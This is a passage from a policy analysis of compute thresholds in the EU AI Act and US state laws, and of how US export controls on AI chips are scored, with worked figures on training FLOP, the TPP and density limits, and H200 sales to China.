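The minimum contract is for 175,000 node-hours in six months, enough to run 3,200 accelerators for 18 days. At 40% of the FP8 peak, that is 175,000 × 8 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 5 × 10^15, or about 10^25 FLOP. The half of Lux's time that customers pay for comes to ten times as much over a year, about 10^26 FLOP. Both results would be half as large at 16-bit precision, and both assume 40% utilisation, although nobody has yet reported a utilisation figure for Lux. Even so, a single customer with the minimum contract could come close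 to the lower of the two legal thresholds on a machine that ranks 14th in the world by the traditional measure.

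## Thresholds on the training run

A paying customer could come close to 10^25 FLOP on Lux. European law presumes that a model trained with more than that may pose risks to society as a whole. State laws in the US set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer adds up the operations that go into a model, and if the total exceeds the threshold, the developer takes on extra duties to disclose information about the model and manage its risks. None of the laws described here forbids training above its threshold.

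### The lines in law

The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act imposes heavier duties on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". A model meets that condition if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still gives this number.

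A lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission sets it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It based the number on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech, or one built to predict the weather, falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

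Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines took effect a year later.

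Providers allocate their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run, the stage that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining how they reached it. If it is below, they have to keep tracking the total for as long as they develop the model, because later training can take it above the threshold.

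A provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results well below those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safety measures remove the risk, because the Commission regards those measures as part of what the law requires. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

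In the United States, the 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) reported in April 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 and that one biological model appeared to exceed 10^23. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

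States have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Illinois' SB 315 also uses 10^26 operations.

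| Law | Line, FLOP | Additional test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (guideline) | Generates language, images or video | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest it | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Rescinded in January 2025 |
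| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The trillion-parameter model from the first section takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above every threshold in the table. Its mixture-of-experts version takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above only the European thresholds.

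### What goes into the total

A large model is built through many separate computations, and the law has to specify which of them count as training. Under the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its beginning, training includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission derives from this the general rule that a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

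Synthetic data is text that another model has written for use in training. If this data is private, the provider has to count the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it later discarded. The Commission reasons that the provider needed the full set to find the samples it kept. If the data is publicly accessible, the provider can leave out the compute used to generate it, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text. A provider that generates one large collection and uses different parts of it for several models has to decide how much of the compute to assign to each.

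The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Failed experiments therefore do not count, nor does exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. The Commission also excludes tests of the finished model and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

A more consequential exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model acquires abilities that took far more computation to develop, but the provider does not have to count the training of the larger model. The practical reason is that the larger model may belong to another company or have been used to train dozens of others. As a result, two models with similar abilities can have very different totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation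 among the ways to get around a threshold, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run between organisations that report separately.

The Commission treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If the original developer continues to train its model, the Commission considers the result the same model and adds the new compute to the total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Outsiders often do not know the original figure, so for those cases the Commission provides fixed thresholds of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

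Few modifications come near this limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so another company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it to reach the limit, equivalent to training it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. Fine-tuning for a particular purpose usually takes a tiny fraction of that. A company could therefore remove a model's safety training, or train it in a dangerous speciality, without becoming a provider under this rule.

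### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Beforehand, an older model of the same size generated 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer kept a tenth of it as extra training data. After pre-training, the new model generates 4 trillion tokens of answers for reinforcement learning, and the developer trains it on a tenth of those. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters. The amounts in the last two rows of the table are assumptions.

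| Work | FLOP, in units of 10^24 | Counts towards the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.40 | Yes |
| Training on 0.5 trillion synthetic tokens | 0.30 | Yes |
| Writing 5 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.00 | Yes, if the text is private |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens of answers | 0.80 | Yes |
| Training on 0.4 trillion tokens of answers | 0.24 | Yes |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | 2.98 | No |
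| Failed experiments | 1.50 | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.20 | No |

The Commission's guidelines do not mention the answers written during reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. Counting them brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Under a narrower rule that counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, the total would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission uses this rule for its 10^23 criterion. If the developer published all 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, the total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24, also below the threshold. An unadjusted log of everything the chips did would give 1.54 × 10^25, although the finished model is identical in all of these cases.

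Generating the synthetic text with a larger model would take more computation. A model with a trillion parameters would use 10^25 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens, as much as the entire threshold. The computation used to train that model would still not count.

The Commission's 30% margin of error also matters near the threshold. A developer whose true total is 1.07 × 10^25 could report 8.3 × 10^24 in good faith. The developer must document its assumptions, which the Commission can then check.

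California's definition would raise similar questions for a model ten times as expensive to train. It explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data.

### The case for counting compute

Heim, who also worked on the study by Erben and colleagues, describes the threshold as a trigger for closer examination, after which other evidence should determine what the developer has to do. Supporters of these thresholds do not claim that computation is dangerous in itself. Heim's case depends on several properties of training compute, some of which are better supported than others.

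One reason to base thresholds on training computation is that developers can measure it, and it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Either of those alone can mislead. Among the eight small models that the Commission examined, one with 600 million parameters took more computation to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

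Regulators, however, have to rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking the reported numbers or finding undisclosed runs in any of the three jurisdictions it examined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, illustrates the danger with an earlier AI rule in New York. That rule let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, so many did nothing.

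Heim replies that a cloud company could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This would work for developers who rent their chips, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to confirm its usage. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from both counting methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

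Compute also has the advantage that developers can estimate it in advance, so a law can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is difficult to require good training-data practices from a developer who learns after release that the law applies. Reinforcement learning and later updates weaken this advantage. The developer in the example above could have planned only the pre-training run and crossed the threshold months later.

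The most disputed premise is that more computation means more capability, and therefore more risk. The scaling laws described in the first section support it for models of the same design trained in similar ways. Heim adds that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts training compute to avoid the law will normally get a weaker model. A developer could, however, lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

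The relationship is looser across different kinds of models. Image and language models take very different amounts of computation, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and the harm a model does also depends on how its developer releases it and who adopts it. Even among language models, Erben and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers came to rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that pre-training compute was once a reasonable basis for regulation, but they now use it as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

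The remaining premise is that high thresholds exempt small developers because large runs are expensive. Heim assumes an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which he considers optimistic. At 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP cost about $130,000, 10^25 FLOP about $13 million and 10^26 FLOP about $130 million, not counting staff or experiments. A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempts almost everyone except large companies and very well-funded start-ups. A threshold of 10^25 exempts universities and most small firms, but a start-up with substantial investment could cross it. The 10^23 threshold exempts few companies that train language models commercially, which may be acceptable because the duties attached to it are light. These costs fall as chips improve, so each threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers.

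### Better algorithms

If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, a model matching the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP run would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, below the American threshold, and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP after four years, below the European one as well. The actual rate is uncertain and varies with the task, but any steady improvement would eventually bring such a model below both thresholds.

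Whether this is a defect depends on the law's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms are less of a problem for that purpose because they also help the developers of the largest models, so the largest training runs usually still produce the strongest models. The Commission takes a similar view of the AI Act, under which the level that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve.

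A law against a particular danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, would instead have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, since the danger remains when stronger models appear. A legislator cannot use one number both to follow the frontier and to guard against a fixed danger, because the first aim requires raising it and the second requires lowering it.

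Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim considers the hardware reason misplaced. A better chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper, but it does not change what a model trained with that many operations can do. Cheaper hardware does affect how many developers can reach the threshold, which matters if the aim is to spare small companies.

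### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if its operator gives it more computation for each task. It can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and select the best one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the thresholds of the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, along with the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none counts this computation. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer.

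A single user can do this with little computing power, none of which would add to the model's training total. The 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer, which would take an H100 at 40% utilisation roughly 5 seconds. A thousand attempts would take about an hour and a half. Generating text usually keeps a chip less busy than training does, so the real time would be longer, but an ordinary customer could still afford it.

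Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model that has already been trained, or use more computation when the model is run. Ansari also cites Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more computation does not always bring more risk.

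European regulators could respond by interpreting "training" more broadly, though *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the phrase in Article 51 can cover reasoning models unless they stretch it quite far. The Commission's later guidelines partly broaden the meaning, since their general rule counts the computation a model uses to write answers while learning to reason. They do not count the computation it uses to answer customers, and it is hard to see how they could, because that total would grow with every question and depend on the model's popularity.

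Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model if regulators have other ways to find the rest. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models below the threshold. Both depend on someone noticing the model, which usually happens after its release. If users can download the model, that may be too late to prevent misuse.

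### How many models the lines will cover

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers a larger share of new models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how quickly this will happen. It projects how much computation developers will use for training in total and how they will divide it among larger and smaller models, then counts the projected models above each threshold.

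"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on exporting model weights, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. The paper also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. The intervals are wide because the result is sensitive to how fast spending grows and how developers divide it among models. A slowdown in investment would reduce the numbers.

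Regulators' workload may grow more slowly than the number of models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, and many of the 165 will probably come from a few companies, which can reuse much of their safety documentation. Even so, the forecast is far above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues consider a sensible target. If the number of covered models rises that much, the Commission will have to spend less staff time on each model or examine only some models closely.

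Raising the threshold would help only for a while. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* refers to a proposal to raise the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and review it regularly. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year in recent years, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in about 17 months. In the median forecast, the higher threshold would still cover 81 models by the end of 2028, about half as many as the present threshold would cover by then.

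Laws differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can change its number by delegated act, without a new law. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Executive Order 14110 gave a similar power to the US Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given it to a state agency. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must consider changes each year from 2027 but can only recommend them to the legislature.

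### Alternatives to a fixed number

A threshold could rise automatically if the law defined it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run and found that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would be just below it.

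A threshold tied to the largest training run would follow the frontier, but it would make planning harder for developers. A company starting a run could not know whether a competitor would soon raise the threshold, and the size of the largest run is usually known only from outside estimates. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing a figure once a year, although it would still need reliable data from developers. The rule would also release a developer from its duties for a model once someone else had trained a larger one, even though the first model had not become any safer.

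Capability tests address the risk more directly. If a law is meant to prevent cyberattacks, it makes sense to test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, just as regulators test children's products for lead. Bommasani and colleagues consider this approach promising but note that experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. A test of general ability would also miss some dangerous models that are good at only one thing, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

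Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition requires no estimate of compute, but how many models it covers depends on the pace of progress. It covers many when progress is fast but very few when progress is slow, because last year's best score is then close to this year's.

SB 1047 included a spending threshold of $100 million in training costs. This is close to the cost of 10^26 FLOP at Heim's price, so the two measures would have covered similar models at the time. But prices differ between companies, so a developer paying $1.80 per chip-hour would spend about $126 million on such a run, while one paying $1.20 would spend $84 million and be exempt with the same model. For a company that owns its chips, whether it crossed the threshold would also depend on how it accounts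 for their purchase. Bommasani and colleagues therefore consider compute the more practical measure.

They also advise against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The revenue test in SB 53 excludes large companies that are only experimenting, because it applies only to developers already above 10^26 FLOP. But a start-up with little revenue can train a very capable model with investors' money and remain exempt from the heavier duties, although California still requires it to publish a report on its model.

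A law can also use several measures together, which makes it harder to evade but less predictable for developers. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission may consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold, including the number of parameters, the cost of training, benchmark results and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. When a threshold covers a harmless model, Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with enough technical knowledge could grant an exemption quickly.

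## Thresholds on the chip

A threshold on training runs relies on developers to count their own operations, whereas export controls on chips use figures that the manufacturer publishes and a laboratory can check. Export controls also apply before anyone trains a model. The United States has restricted sales of powerful computers to rival states since the 1940s. It has changed its method of scoring computers several times, as fast machines became ordinary products and AI made low-precision arithmetic more important.

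### How the early limits kept rising

Until the mid-1980s, the US government controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. The personal computer made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of machines through many dealers. To separate supercomputers from office equipment, officials used a score called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score was based on the peak speed of a machine's processors and weighted each operation on b-bit numbers by 1/3 + b/96. A 64-bit operation counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half.

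The government soon had to raise its limits. From January 1996, most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS needed no licence, compared with 1,500 before. In August 2000, the limit for countries such as Russia and China rose to 28,000, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a further increase in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000, nearly seven times the August 2000 limit.

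*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the US government, had already explained why no fixed threshold could last. It proposed a test with two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of machines that a country of concern can obtain despite export controls, because it builds them itself or because they are too small, numerous and widely sold to control. The upper bound is the speed needed for the feared military applications. A limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without keeping computers from those countries. If the limit is above the upper bound, machines fast enough for the feared applications can be exported freely. No workable limit exists once the lower bound exceeds the upper one.

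In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications, in weapons research and development, began at about 7,000. Another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit could still be set between the bounds, but the study expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended a review at least once a year.

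The test depends on an accurate estimate of what foreigners can obtain. GAO's *Export Controls* criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. A law for the fiscal year 1998 required the president to justify each increase with a report on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. For the 2002 increase, the government relied on a forecast from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit. The industry predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available, but IT World Canada reported that GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a server.

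Buyers could also get around the controls by linking many weaker machines. In December 2000, GAO concluded that this had made the controls ineffective, and it called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, expressed in "weighted teraflops". It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and multiplies a processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a type long used in supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise.

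Adjusted peak performance suits a law concerned with simulation, but it is a poor measure of AI performance. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it scores about 20 weighted teraflops. Its much higher 16-bit speed does not count toward the score.

### How to score an AI chip

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, introduced a score that covers low-precision arithmetic. Exporters complained that they could calculate it in several ways, so a year later BIS defined it more precisely and named it total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, TPP is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Since each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations,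 the formula for a chip with a published speed in FLOP/s becomes

TPP = peak trillion FLOP/s × bits.

A chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any precision. The H100 scores 67 × 64 = 4,288 at 64 bits, 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,832. The 64-bit result alone would put the H100 below the main control threshold of 4,800. The calculation excludes the extra speed Nvidia advertises for structured sparsity.

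Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of this silicon, which gives it a density of 19.4. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP and performance density are the same as the H100's. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with the same silicon area but much less usable computing power, 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

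| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

These scores determine whether a chip falls under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits for processors in paragraphs a and b. BIS added paragraph c, on memory, in December 2024.

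| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | Not used (covers high-bandwidth memory) | Not used |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful data-centre chips. Paragraph b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so most gaming hardware is not controlled. For the chips in paragraph b, and for gaming chips with a TPP above 4,800, the 2023 rule allowed sellers to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China instead of applying for a licence. BIS could object during that time.

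The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a total of 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS was worried about resale through third countries. It set a presumption of denial for sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, and a presumption of approval for most sales to the remaining countries.

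The H20 falls just outside paragraphs a and b. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one part of paragraph b begins, and its density is below the 3.2 at which the other part begins. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence when the 2023 limits took effect.

### Why performance density replaced the bandwidth limit

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a score of at least 4,800, just below that of Nvidia's A100, and connections that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. The reasoning was that a large model needs many chips, and slow links would make them less useful together.

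Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links slow training only slightly. In the trillion-parameter example from the first section, the exchange between eight chips would take 0.23 milliseconds per token instead of 0.1, on top of 1.9 milliseconds of arithmetic. Each token would take 6 to 7% longer, or less if the chips calculate while they exchange data. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

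Removing the bandwidth condition brought the A800 and H800 under control. But a limit on TPP alone would have encouraged makers to divide a powerful processor into several smaller ones, each just under 4,800. Four such chips would have a higher combined TPP than one H100. The density limits make this approach expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes paragraph b only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of silicon. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, and they contain nearly seven times as much silicon.

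A gap remains because chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt whatever their performance density. Ten such chips could match an H100's peak speed on about the same amount of silicon. The buyer would have to connect ten chips instead of one and handle the extra traffic between them, so the gap may matter more for small models than for frontier training.

### Why memory came under control

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip often has to wait for its memory. This is especially common when a model generates text, because the chip must read all the active parameters for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. An H100 can read those parameters at most 48 times per second, and an H20 57 times. The H20 can therefore generate text faster for a single user, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. With many users, the chip can use each reading of the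 parameters for all of them at once, and the H100's faster arithmetic becomes an advantage again.

This speed comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Advanced AI models and supercomputers need its capacity and bandwidth, but a limit on finished AI chips did not stop a Chinese company from designing its own processor and buying the memory abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore added the memory itself to ECCN 3A090. Paragraph c covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre.

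Chinese designers can also order processors from foreign manufacturers, which may not know what a chip is for. In January 2025, BIS began to require these manufacturers, and the companies that package chips, to carry out more checks. A low transistor count is one way to show that a chip is not a controlled AI processor. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a packaged chip without high-bandwidth memory can qualify with fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027 and fewer than 40 billion from 2029. The H100 has 80 billion. The limit rises because ordinary chips also gain transistors over time, much as the MTOPS limits rose as ordinary computers became faster.

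The H20 was exempt until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government allowed the sales a few months later. Neither decision involved a change in the H20's TPP or in the limits of ECCN 3A090.

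### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The published limits did not change, so the H200 still needs a licence. But under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications for certain exports to China and Macau case by case. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse them.

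The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just below both ceilings, with a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. The bandwidth ceiling would exclude a chip that, like the H20, combined modest processing performance with very fast memory.

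To qualify for this review, an exporter must meet a series of conditions:

- Exports must not delay any order from a US customer, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for the United States.
- The chips sent to China and Macau may have no more than half the aggregate TPP of the same product already shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users or serve weapons programmes, and such users must not get remote access to them.
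- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list intended remote users with ties to China or six other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the specifications.

The more favourable review applies only to US exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips therefore pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff. Shipments directly to China from Taiwan or another country still face a presumption of refusal.

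The cap on quantity is unusual for a chip control. It allows China's supply to grow with US purchases of the same model and sets no fixed limit on the total. It also doesn't take newer chips into account, so US companies could move to better models while China kept receiving H200s, up to half the number those companies had already bought.

### How many chips have reached China

In March 2026, Nvidia announced that it was restarting production for Chinese customers, but it had not yet earned revenue from them. By May the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, who could buy up to 75,000 chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that Nvidia had still delivered no chips, and that buyers had held back after guidance from their own government.

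Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper chip family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

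These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips at the H100's release price of $34,000, while 600,000 chips would cost about $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, but it has not explained the difference. If all 600,000 went through the licensing system, the 50% cap means that US customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s.

The difference between chips sold and chips installed matters for training. With 10,000 H200s at 40% utilisation, a company could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, but a run of 10^26 would take 293 days. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in principle finish the larger run in five days. If the reports are accurate, the Chinese government is for now keeping out more H200s than it has let in. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Georgetown University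 researcher Jacob Feldgoise also says that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them.

### Shortages, smuggling and rented chips

Some Chinese developers have complained about a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than its leading competitors, partly because it was trained with less compute. Both statements may be self-serving, since a company that has fallen behind can blame the controls. But DeepSeek had reasons not to advertise a weakness, and its account fits what Chinese companies have done to obtain chips.

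Chinese developers have rented chips abroad. After the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, a practice that the United States restricted in November 2026. Companies would have had less reason to accept the cost and legal risk of renting abroad if they could have bought enough chips at home, so the trade suggests that the controls created a shortage. The number of chips in China therefore understates the computing power that Chinese developers could use.

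Smuggling is harder to measure because those involved hide it. Trade statistics can show that a country imports far more chips than its economy seems to need, but not whether the chips stayed there, went on to China or served Chinese customers remotely. Researchers also use court cases, press investigations and dealers' advertisements, then estimate how much trade these sources missed. Using such evidence, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

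If those 140,000 chips were all H100s and worked in one place, they could complete almost five runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The number of chips at the bottom of the range could not complete one. Smuggling could therefore be a minor problem or a major source of training compute, depending on the true number. Smuggled chips are also likely to be scattered among many buyers, who may struggle to get repairs and technical support, so a count of chips overstates their value for a frontier run.

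### China's own chips

Chinese companies have worked harder on their own accelerators since 2022. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as behind Nvidia's chips but increasingly good enough for training and running models. Outside analysts put its performance at about 780 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which would give it a TPP of around 12,500. By this measure, a Chinese company can already design a chip far above the US threshold of 4,800.

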